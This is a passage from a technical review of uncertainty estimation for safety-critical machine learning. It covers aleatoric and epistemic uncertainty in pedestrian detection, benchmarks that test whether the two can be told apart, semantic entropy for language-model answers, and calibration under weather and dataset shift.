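| 4 | How the situation is structured | Whether the team knows what can count as a pedestrian | A ranking or a judgement in words |

Aleatoric uncertainty is at level 1. Levels 2 to 4 are all forms of ignorance, but more tests of the same kind reliably reduce only the uncertainty at level 2. The uncertainty at each level can range from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to complete ignorance. Burton and Herd would have high confidence in an argument only if its uncertainty was mild at all four levels. They consider an earlier safety case convincing by comparable standards, but it was for a simple function whose environment and model the developers could describe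 with high certainty.

### Missed pedestrians below the target rate

In a seminar talk of the same title, Burton (2023) gives the example of a safety requirement that the network detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Suppose the target is at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and a test with 70,000 separate encounters produces two misses. The measured rate is 0.29 in 10,000, and the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.90 in 10,000, so the network appears to meet the target.

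Data noise causes some misses, for instance at dusk. It may well have caused the two misses in the test, and the measured rate accounts for such misses as long as the test had a realistic share of dusk and rain. Measurements of the camera in low light could provide further evidence. So could having several people label the same images independently, which shows how often an image is too poor for anyone to tell what it shows. The vehicle can also use the network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to slow down when visibility is bad.

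The developer can address the network's epistemic uncertainty by breaking the results down by type of pedestrian and testing the rare types separately. If the developer stages 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users and the network misses none of them, the miss rate for this group is below one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, the group then adds at most 0.01 misses per 10,000 encounters to the overall rate. A miss rate of one in a thousand might still be too high for wheelchair users. Ensemble disagreement could help find other types that need such a test, but only types that appear in images the developer has already collected.

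Other doubts concern data the team never collected. Suppose the test drives were all in summer, but in February one pedestrian in 2,000 wears a carnival costume, and the network misses half of these pedestrians. The costumes add 2.5 misses per 10,000 encounters, so the true rate in February is nearly three times the target. The confidence interval was correct only for summer. As with the unknown road sign, an ensemble might give no warning.

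Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty about what counts as a pedestrian at level 4, meaning that it is severe and may amount to ignorance. They suggest changing the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not, and developers no longer need a complete list of what pedestrians look like. They also suggest restricting the environment and continuing to collect observations after release.

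Labelling errors are another source of uncertainty that the network's outputs cannot show. Suppose the labellers and the network both missed the same 14 half-hidden pedestrians in the test images. The test would not count these as misses, so the measured miss rate would still be 0.29 in 10,000, while the true rate along the test route would be about 2.3 in 10,000. The members of an ensemble trained on labels with the same omissions would probably all predict that nobody was there.

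A developer might respond by adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Burton and Herd argue that the safety case must then also support the claim that the detector works, which they find hard to do. Defining an unfamiliar input precisely requires first defining the familiar ones, which again raises the question of what a pedestrian is. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there are few cases for testing the detector. Even a detector that finds them all may prevent few accidents if most missed pedestrians appear in ordinary images. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests with synthetic images, and experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs cause errors. A developer who uses an uncertainty estimate in a safety case therefore has to show how often the estimate is wrong.

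Burton and Herd's argument excludes random hardware faults and systematic faults. They explicitly assume that a separate argument covers these faults. Their structure thus follows ISO 21448, and they don't try to convert between the random/systematic and aleatoric/epistemic categories.

They do expect the argument to change over time. Observations from service can confirm the team's assumptions about the environment, and the operator may then relax restrictions. If the observations contradict those assumptions, the operator may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until there is a new argument. In his talk, Burton was cautiously optimistic that machine learning will eventually be safe enough, but he asked for what level of complexity. He placed linear regression for "virtual sensors" at the easy end of the scale and deep networks for detecting pedestrians at the hard end.

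### Epistemic uncertainty in the definition of safety

According to Burton and Herd, ignorance weakens the argument that a system is safe. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) includes ignorance in its definition of safety, which is the reduction or minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, and epistemic uncertainty is present when they are unknown or only partly known.

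The definitions differ when two detectors miss pedestrians at the same true rate, but one has been through 70,000 test encounters and the other through 700. In Burton and Herd's terms, the actual failure rates are equal and the assurance differs. By Varshney's definition, the well-tested detector is safer. This sounds odd for a pedestrian, who faces the same danger from both, but is more reasonable for a regulator, who has to decide which detector to allow without knowing the true rates.

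Varshney mainly criticises the usual training objective, minimising the average error on the training data. That objective addresses risk, but he gives three reasons why it is insufficient for safety. The training data may follow a different distribution from the inputs in use, or may lack examples of rare conditions. A system in use also makes only a limited number of predictions, so its results can be much worse than its average. For example, a diagnostic model with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 9 percent chance of getting at least two of its first 50 patients wrong. Varshney discusses this third problem alongside epistemic uncertainty, but when the error rate is known, the variation is pure chance and would count as aleatoric in machine learning.

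In practice, his definition can favour a model with a higher average error. One of his suggestions is to borrow the idea of a safety margin from mechanical engineering. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model for them. The developer then chooses the model that minimises

$$\max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big) .$$

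Suppose a neural network misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in the city where the team tested it, but might miss 100 in 10,000 in another city. A simpler model misses 2 in 10,000 in both. If these are the only candidates, the network can be worse than the better choice by up to 98 in 10,000, and the simpler model by at most 1 in 10,000. The margin therefore favours the simpler model, while test results from the first city alone would favour the network. Using the margin protects only against conditions that somebody has included in θ, so it would not have helped with the carnival costumes unless the team had thought of them.

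Varshney also considers the reject option, in which a model gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Classifiers usually reject inputs close to the decision boundary. This works where there are many training examples, because the boundary there runs through the region where the classes overlap, so closeness to it indicates data noise. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends largely on the learning method, and an input can be far from it even when the model's answer has no good basis. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine inputs with a rare combination of features, however confident the model is.

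## Experiments on telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

An engineer might buy a better camera if a network's aleatoric estimate is high, or collect more training images if its epistemic estimate is high. Both decisions assume that the two estimates measure different things. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and, more recently, by comparing the estimates with known true values. The estimates often show that a network is uncertain, but they are much less reliable for telling whether that uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

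### How the estimators arrive at two numbers

For a network that predicts a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, developers can add a second output. The first output is the prediction μ, and the other is an estimate σ² of how widely the true values scatter around it. For each training example with true value y, training then minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12 \log \sigma^2 .$$

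A large σ² makes errors add less to the loss but also adds a penalty. If the squared errors on a group of similar images average 4 square metres, the loss is lowest when σ² is 4 square metres. Researchers use σ² as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, but training fits it to the remaining errors whatever their cause, so it also includes errors that occur because the model is too simple.

An epistemic estimate requires several models. Dropout sampling gets them from a single network by switching off a random part in each run, so repeated runs on the same image give different outputs. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, describes the usual calculation. The aleatoric estimate is the average of the predicted variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the predicted means. Suppose four runs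 predict 19, 20, 21 and 20 metres, with variances of 4, 5, 4 and 3 square metres. The aleatoric estimate is then 4 square metres and the epistemic estimate is 0.5 square metres.

Deep ensembles use the same formulas, but with separately trained networks instead of repeated runs. Classifiers don't predict a variance in metres, so researchers usually split the entropy of the predictions into expected entropy and mutual information.

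Evidential networks need only one run. They output a whole distribution over the class probabilities, which for two classes works like a pair of counts. Equal counts always give a 50/50 prediction, but higher counts mean more evidence for it:

| Counts for "pedestrian" and "post" | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 and 5 | 0.93 bits | 0.07 bits |
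| 50 and 50 | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |

The theorems of Bengs and his colleagues give reason to doubt that training makes such counts reflect the real amount of evidence.

None of these methods directly measures how unusual an input is. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, therefore treat this as a third kind, "domain uncertainty". In their illustration, the networks of an ensemble all fit nearly the same curve across a stretch with little training data, so their disagreement is low there. The paper is about functional safety and lists "random" and "systematic" as other names for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, but it does not connect either to the IEC's classes of failure.

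### Adding noise and removing data

The standard test changes the training data and retrains the network. Swapping some of the labels at random adds noise that no model can predict. Removing training examples leaves the noise as it was but gives the network less to learn from. If the estimates are separate, they should respond like this:

| Change to the training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
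|---|---|---|
| Swap labels at random | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Remove examples | Stays about the same | Rises |

Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper, which helped popularise the two terms in machine learning, described similar behaviour, stating that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", whereas epistemic uncertainty does. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this claim misleading, along with what the 2017 paper implies about the effect of more data.

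*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022) compared dropout, ensembles and two related methods. It found aleatoric estimates unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, particularly in regression, where a model might output the same variance everywhere. A steady aleatoric estimate can therefore mean that the model hasn't learned how noisy the unfamiliar inputs are. Of the methods compared, ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best.

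Developers of new methods often check only that the epistemic estimate rises with less training data and that the aleatoric estimate rises with label noise. For example, *JANUS* (2026) reports that its epistemic estimate fell by 47 percent as the share of a small wine data set used for training grew from 40 to 100 percent, and that its aleatoric estimate nearly tripled in a region of a flower data set with 50 percent label noise. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) shows why such results are not enough. A method that reported total uncertainty under both names would pass both checks. Testing separation requires checking that less training data does not raise the aleatoric estimate and that label noise does not raise the epistemic one.

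*JUCAL* reports how estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty changed as the training data grew. The epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six data sets with one version of the method and on five of them with another. The aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall.

The remaining case in the table, where label noise should not change the epistemic estimate, is less clear-cut. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) points out that data noise itself adds to epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a coin's probability of heads, p, is estimated from 100 tosses, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/100). This is 0.01 for a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time and 0.05 for a fair coin, so the estimate is less certain for the noisier coin. A small rise in the epistemic estimate after label swapping may therefore be correct.

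### Two rankings that are nearly the same

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes). Twelve produce a distribution of predictions that can be split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For each of these, they calculated the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order.

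The correlation between the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. At the upper end of this range, an engineer who used the two estimates to list which images need a better camera and which need more training data would get almost the same images in both lists.

Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet and the network has learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, based on the correlation between the models' epistemic estimates and the disagreement among human labellers. De Jong's group objects more generally to using correlation as a measure, because if the true uncertainties are correlated in a data set, good estimates of them must be too.

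The figure of 0.45 doesn't settle this dispute. When Mucsányi and colleagues compared the methods' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with the labellers' disagreement, nearly all the correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. If even estimates meant to track that disagreement do no better, the disagreement may be too rough a measure to show how strongly the true uncertainties are related. But a correlation of 0.99 is a problem whatever its cause, because the second estimate then adds almost nothing to the first.

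Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with separate methods. They combined the total entropy of an ordinary network with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The two had a correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was the best at recognising corrupted images and had no correlation with the labellers' disagreement. However, they had tuned it on the same type and strength of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger.

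Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be highly correlated when they come from separate methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) describes a system that estimates the two in different ways, but their rank correlation reached 0.91 for one of the models.

A low correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that they are valid, because two random number generators would also have a correlation near zero. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), on tracking objects in video, reports a correlation of 0.048, along with other evidence that includes an epistemic estimate that fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the networks got larger. The drop could mean that larger networks have learned more, but it may also be an example of what other researchers call epistemic collapse. In epistemic collapse,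 the estimate shrinks as networks grow because the models within a large network, or within an ensemble of large networks, all make much the same prediction.

### Changing one kind at a time

De Jong and colleagues made both changes to the training data and checked all four responses. The current version of their paper, from February 2026, uses CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine and recordings of brain signals. They trained on between 1 and 100 percent of the data, and separately swapped between 0 and 100 percent of the labels. The true uncertainties U_a and U_e cannot be observed, so they used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in.

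With u_a and u_e for the two estimates and ρ for correlation, their error score is

$$\tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big).$$

A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. A method that reports the total twice scores 0.5, because it gets the first two terms right and the last two completely wrong. This makes the average scores over the four data sets easier to judge:

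| Source of the different models | Predicted variances | Entropy split |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| DropConnect (switches off connections) | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Flipout (draws random weights) | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.59 | 0.43 |

In the middle column, the network predicts a variance for its raw class scores, similar to how it would for a distance. On average, every method in this column does worse than reporting the total uncertainty twice. The entropy split does better, but even its best average is closer to 0.5 than to 0. The paper describes ensembles as the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average in its table.

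Most of the error comes from estimates changing when they should not. The aleatoric estimates generally rose as the training set grew, although the labels were no noisier. A likely reason is that a network can fit a few hundred images almost perfectly and then make overconfident predictions on new ones. In earlier experiments by Wimmer and her colleagues, the aleatoric estimate usually fell with more data. An engineer therefore cannot correct for the error by assuming it always goes in the same direction.

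An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave the best result. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of training data almost perfectly (error 0.026) and hardly responded to label noise (error 0.015). Its aleatoric estimate followed the label noise but also changed with the amount of data (error 0.947). A rise in this ensemble's epistemic estimate would therefore be good evidence that data are missing, but a change in its aleatoric estimate could come from either label noise or the amount of data.

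This result may not hold for networks that start from pretrained weights, as many teams' networks do. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same pretrained weights on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were tiny and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost fully mixed. The error score was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for networks trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining may explain some of the differences that Mucsányi's group found between data sets. It cannot explain all the high correlations, because that group's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and had higher correlations than the ImageNet networks.

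The score is also flawed because correlation ignores the size of a change, so an estimate that rose only from 1.00 to 1.01 in step with the accuracy would count as a complete failure. The experiments also compare averages over whole data sets, whereas a vehicle has to respond to individual images. De Jong and colleagues conclude that separated uncertainties are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" where the stakes are high.

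### Known noise and known ignorance

Benchmarks from 2026 use better reference values. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, head and neck scans and photographs of the retina, in which four or five doctors had outlined the same structures. In theory, the aleatoric estimate should be better for predicting where the doctors disagree, and the epistemic estimate for detecting images that differ from the training data.

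For most models and tasks, the estimate that theory recommends performed better. An earlier benchmark of medical and street images, ValUES, had often found that it did not. Ensembles performed best, and a simple ensemble of five ordinary networks did very well at every task. With the other methods, however, how well a model recognised unusual images also depended on the aleatoric method used, which should not have mattered. Christensen and colleagues also found epistemic collapse, in which epistemic uncertainty was so small that total uncertainty was nearly the same as aleatoric uncertainty. They warn that their measure compares performance on tasks and does not directly show whether the estimates are independent.

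Another approach is to train separate parts of the network for the two estimates. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes one part that learns to predict the model's reducible errors and another that learns how much human labellers disagree. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a related design and found that removing the aleatoric part left the epistemic estimate unchanged. Such a design needs several labels for each training example or some other record of ambiguity. The removal test shows only that the parts of the network are independent, and both could still respond to the same cause in the data.

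Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated artificial outputs from random functions with known noise. This let them calculate which functions remained plausible given the training data, and compare the estimates of 17 methods with the correct answer.

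For squared error, they divide the expected error of a prediction into

$$\text{noise} \;+\; \text{spread of the plausible functions} \;+\; (\text{their average} - \text{the prediction})^2 .$$

Noise is the aleatoric part, and the other two terms together are the epistemic part. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance. The noise has a variance of 4 square metres, and the functions that fit the data predict 30 metres on average, with a variance of 1. If the network predicts 33 metres, the last term is (33 − 30)² = 9, so the epistemic part is 10 and the total is 14.

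Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods tracked the spread more closely than the full epistemic part. In the example, such a method might report an epistemic uncertainty near 1 although the correct value is 10. It would miss the network's bias, which matters most when looking for systematic failures. The two methods that came closest build on Gaussian processes, a standard way to describe random functions. Gaussian processes also generated one of the three families of artificial outputs, which may have helped these methods. All the tasks used tables of numbers, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for camera images.

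### Assigning errors to causes

Engineers usually want to know why a system failed, as well as why it was uncertain. In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) tried to assign a classifier's errors to three causes: a model that is too limited, noise in the data, and a shift between the training data and the data in use.

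Their tool, Risk Advisor, is a second model that learns from the training data where the original classifier goes wrong. It consists of ten models built from decision trees, and its three scores work as follows:

1. The predicted probability of an error indicates model limits. If a classifier draws a straight boundary where a curved one is needed, it gets whole regions wrong, and the second model can learn where they are.
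2. The expected entropy of that prediction indicates noise. Suppose that classes overlap and the classifier is wrong on 30 percent of the examples in a region. The second model can then only predict an error with a probability of 0.3, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits.
3. Disagreement among the ten models indicates a shift, because none of them has learned from examples in that region.

Lahoti and colleagues also ran tests on artificial data, where they had built in the cause of the uncertainty. They gave a classifier with a straight boundary two concentric circles to separate, left one cluster of points out of the training data, and added noise to make two crescent-shaped classes overlap. In each test, the score for the built-in cause was high in the region affected by that cause. But each data set contained only one of the three causes, and they judged the results from maps of the scores.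 They did not measure how often the tool would identify the right cause if all three were present.

The experiments on real data tested only the score for shift, because the researchers found it difficult to establish which errors came from noise or model limits. For example, they trained classifiers on white wine and tested them on red, or trained them on American heart patients and added patients from other countries for testing. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case, which is 0.5 for guessing. The results ranged from 0.91 for one of the wine classifiers to 0.48 for a classifier trained on men's census records and tested on both sexes. The paper says the results were always above 0.5, but its own table contradicts this.

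These tests labeled each case by where it came from, not by why the classifier got it wrong, so a red wine counted as a case to find even if the classifier judged it correctly. The tests therefore measure how well a tool detects shift, and there is still little evidence that such a tool can assign real failures to their causes.

The scores did help in choosing new training data. On the heart data, adding the reserve cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy on the new patients from about 60 to 90 percent after a fifth of the reserve had been added. With other ways of choosing cases, accuracy stayed near 70 percent, even with twice as much data.

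### When the same question gets different answers

A pedestrian detector with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image. A language model usually doesn't give the same answer each time, because a program picks each next word at random according to the probabilities the model calculates. Developers can therefore ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary.

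Counting different wordings would exaggerate this variation, since "once a year" and "every twelve months" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, counts meanings instead. Suppose that a technician asks how often to test a certain valve:

1. The program samples ten answers to the question.
2. Another model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Five mean once a year, three mean every six months and two mean every two years.
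3. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group is the probability of that meaning: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. The entropy of these shares is 1.49 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0 bits, however different their wording, and ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits.

High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answer. But if all ten answers are "every two years" and the correct interval is one year, semantic entropy is zero. The method can detect errors that vary between samples, but not an error that the model repeats, which might come from an outdated manual in the training data.

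Variation between samples can come from either kind of uncertainty, so it is not equivalent to data noise, aleatoric uncertainty or random failure. A model may give varied answers because it has not learned the valve's test interval, or because the question has several correct answers, as with "Name a river in France." The amount of variation also depends on a setting in the sampling program. If the program always picks the most probable word, the variation largely disappears, although the model's epistemic uncertainty is unchanged.

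Under IEC 61508, a wrong answer is still a systematic failure even though the answers vary. The variation isn't a random hardware failure, because no part has degraded. A new computer would give equally varied answers, and an engineer could in principle reproduce each one by restoring the random number generator to the same state.

Repetition can help in a way that it cannot for a fixed detector, though. The 2026 paper *The Hot Mess of AI* divides the errors of AI models into bias and variance, and a simple case shows why this is useful. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let q be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. The expected squared error is then

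$$1-q = \underbrace{(1-q)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Suppose one model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly. Its error of 0.3 consists of 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance. A second model always answers the same 70 percent of the questions correctly and always gets the others wrong. Its average error is also 0.3, but all of it comes from bias. If each question has only two possible answers and the samples are independent, taking the majority of three samples reduces the first model's error rate from 30 to about 22 percent but doesn't change the second model's.

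Delseny and his colleagues treated the variance between networks trained on different data as random error. The variance between samples, unlike the variance between networks, remains in the installed product and affects its users. But a large variance doesn't show whether the developer should provide more training data or the user should ask a clearer question.

### Uncertainty that changes during a conversation

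Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit language-model agents, such as chatbots that can ask questions and look things up. One reason they give is that researchers' definitions contradict each other. Suppose a model can only fit straight lines but the data follow a curve. Some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because a straight-line model would still have it with unlimited data, while others call it epistemic because a better kind of model would remove it.

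This disagreement also affects the experiments. Lahoti's group avoids it by putting model limits in a separate category, while Wizgall's group counts the resulting error as epistemic in its reference values. A method could therefore pass one group's test and fail the other's with the same output.

Their other argument is that the kind of uncertainty can change during a conversation. If a user asks whether "the valve" is due for a test and the plant has twenty valves, the question does not contain enough information for a definite answer. The uncertainty is aleatoric for that input, but the agent can remove it by asking which valve the user means. The reverse can also happen. The agent may look up a test interval it doesn't know and find that the manual is ambiguous. The uncertainty seemed to come from missing knowledge, but the available information cannot remove it.

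Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the choice of inputs. For example, a thermal camera could reduce it by helping to distinguish a pedestrian from a post. Engineers choose a vehicle's cameras before its release, so they can keep the inputs fixed while they classify the uncertainty, but an agent changes its inputs with every question it asks. Kirchhof and colleagues would rather researchers study how agents can notice missing information, ask for it, and explain in words what they are still unsure about.

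## Experiments on distribution shift and calibration

A vehicle's decision to slow down depends on its total uncertainty, so this uncertainty has to be calibrated. Developers can check the calibration on test data, but the result holds only for the mix of conditions in those data.

### An accurate average that hides the fog

Suppose a network that classifies road users reports an error probability of 1 percent for every image. It is wrong on 0.5 percent of the clear-weather images, which make up 95 percent of the test set, and on 10.5 percent of the fog images, which make up the other 5 percent. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1 percent, which matches the reported probability.

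The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big| ,$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total number. The network's predictions all fall into one bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 99 percent, so the ECE is zero. Then winter comes and the share of fog rises to 30 percent:

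| | 5% fog | 30% fog |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error | 1% | 1% |
| Actual error | 1% | 3.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 2.5 percentage points |
| Share of all errors that occur in fog | 52.5% | 90% |

The network and its error rates in clear weather and in fog have not changed, but its overall error rate is now 3.5 times the limit of one in a hundred stated in the safety case. Schäbe's condition B, that the probability distribution must stay the same, no longer holds.

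The zero in the first column is misleading too. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative if it always reports the average. A network that reported 0.5 percent in clear weather and 10.5 percent in fog would have an ECE of zero however common fog was. Developers could have found the problem before winter by calculating the gap separately for each kind of weather, because it was already 0.5 percentage points in clear weather and 9.5 in fog.

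### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well networks stay calibrated under such changes. They distorted images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity, which changes the input but not the correct label. They also tested the networks on classes that were not in the training data, where every answer is wrong and a good model should be very uncertain.

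The experiments compared ordinary networks against dropout, ensembles of ten networks, several approximations to Bayesian learning, and temperature scaling, a simple correction after training. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant T before this conversion, and the developer chooses T to fit held-out data. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 99 percent becomes 91 percent. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

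The table shows the ECE on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A quarter of all combinations of corruption and intensity were at or above the upper quartile:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
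| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as corruption increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and mild corruptions but did worse than other methods under stronger corruption. On ad-click data, it was worse than no correction, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097.

The ensembles' advantage is evidence that epistemic uncertainty is useful even when it isn't separated from total uncertainty. Averaging the networks' predictions lowers the confidence where they disagree. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether extra capacity could explain the result, but networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under strong corruption. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain.

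Ensembles did not solve the problem, however. In a test on DNA sequences, some from bacteria absent from the training data, even the best method was correct on fewer than 65 percent of the predictions it made with at least 90 percent confidence.

### Real shifts and camera images

Artificial corruptions are easy to control but may not resemble the changes a product encounters in use. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new region, in eight tasks with 420 trained models. Ensembles again improved calibration. Starting from a large pretrained model also improved it, although pretraining made it harder to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in de Jong's experiments.

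Other recent results for ensembles are less encouraging. For models that label every pixel of a street scene, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that ensembles labelled corrupted images more accurately but did not reliably correct their confidence.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar failure with satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 encoders (the large pretrained parts of networks that turn images into features) on clean images and on images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of the data sets, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an ECE of 0.023 on clean images, and general-purpose encoders had an ECE of 0.024. At the third level of cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. A developer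 who chose between them using clean images would have had no warning of this difference.

Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss of calibration. One likely reason is that Lehmann and colleagues never changed the encoders' weights. If the members of an ensemble all receive the same misleading features, their predictions are unlikely to differ much.

For driving, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them on another data set with fog, rain, snow and night. The best detector in clear weather, YOLO11m, seems reassuring if one looks only at its ECE:

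| YOLO11m | Clear day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Share of "person" detections that are correct | 75% | 74% |
| Share of people detected | 55% | 36% |

The ECE improved at night, although the detector missed many more people. ECE is calculated only from the detections a model makes, so a person it misses has no confidence score and does not affect the result. A safety case for a pedestrian detector therefore needs a separate figure for misses. The data sets may differ in more than the weather, so darkness may not explain all of the increase in misses.

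Two of the other detectors became overconfident or otherwise less well calibrated in bad weather. DETR's ECE rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. But estimated probabilities can also be too low. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) estimated the probability that each detected box contains a real object, with an ECE of only 0.0011 on new images from the same collection as the training data. In fog from another collection, 17 percent of the boxes with a probability of about 9 percent contained real objects. An engineer therefore can't correct for fog simply by lowering every confidence score.

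### Changing the temperature

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to all inputs, although it may not suit all of them. If the developer of the network in the fog example recalibrates it with winter data, the network reports an error of 3.5 percent for every image, which is right on average. This is seven times the true rate in clear weather but only a third of the true rate in fog. When the fog clears in spring, 3.5 percent is too high on average as well.

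Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data. However, the extra images often worsened calibration under the original conditions. For ensembles, they often worsened calibration even under shift, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better.

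Other methods act during training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on two small-image datasets. That ECE could still be too high for a safety case, which needs an absolute figure for the conditions of use.

*JUCAL* corrects aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with separate constants. If f_m is the score from network m in an ensemble and f̄ is the average score, the corrected score is

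$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1} .$$

The constant c₁ works like a temperature for each network, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the differences between the networks. Consider two networks that have to decide between "pedestrian" and "post", with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3. A score of 0 means 50/50, and higher scores favour "pedestrian":

| Image | Original scores | Corrected scores | Average probability of "pedestrian" |
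|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.0 and 2.2 | 1.8 and 2.4 | 89% before, 89% after |
| Unfamiliar | 1.1 and 3.1 | −0.9 and 5.1 | 85% before, 64% after |
| Unfamiliar, but the networks agree | 2.1 and 2.1 | 2.1 and 2.1 | 89% before, 89% after |

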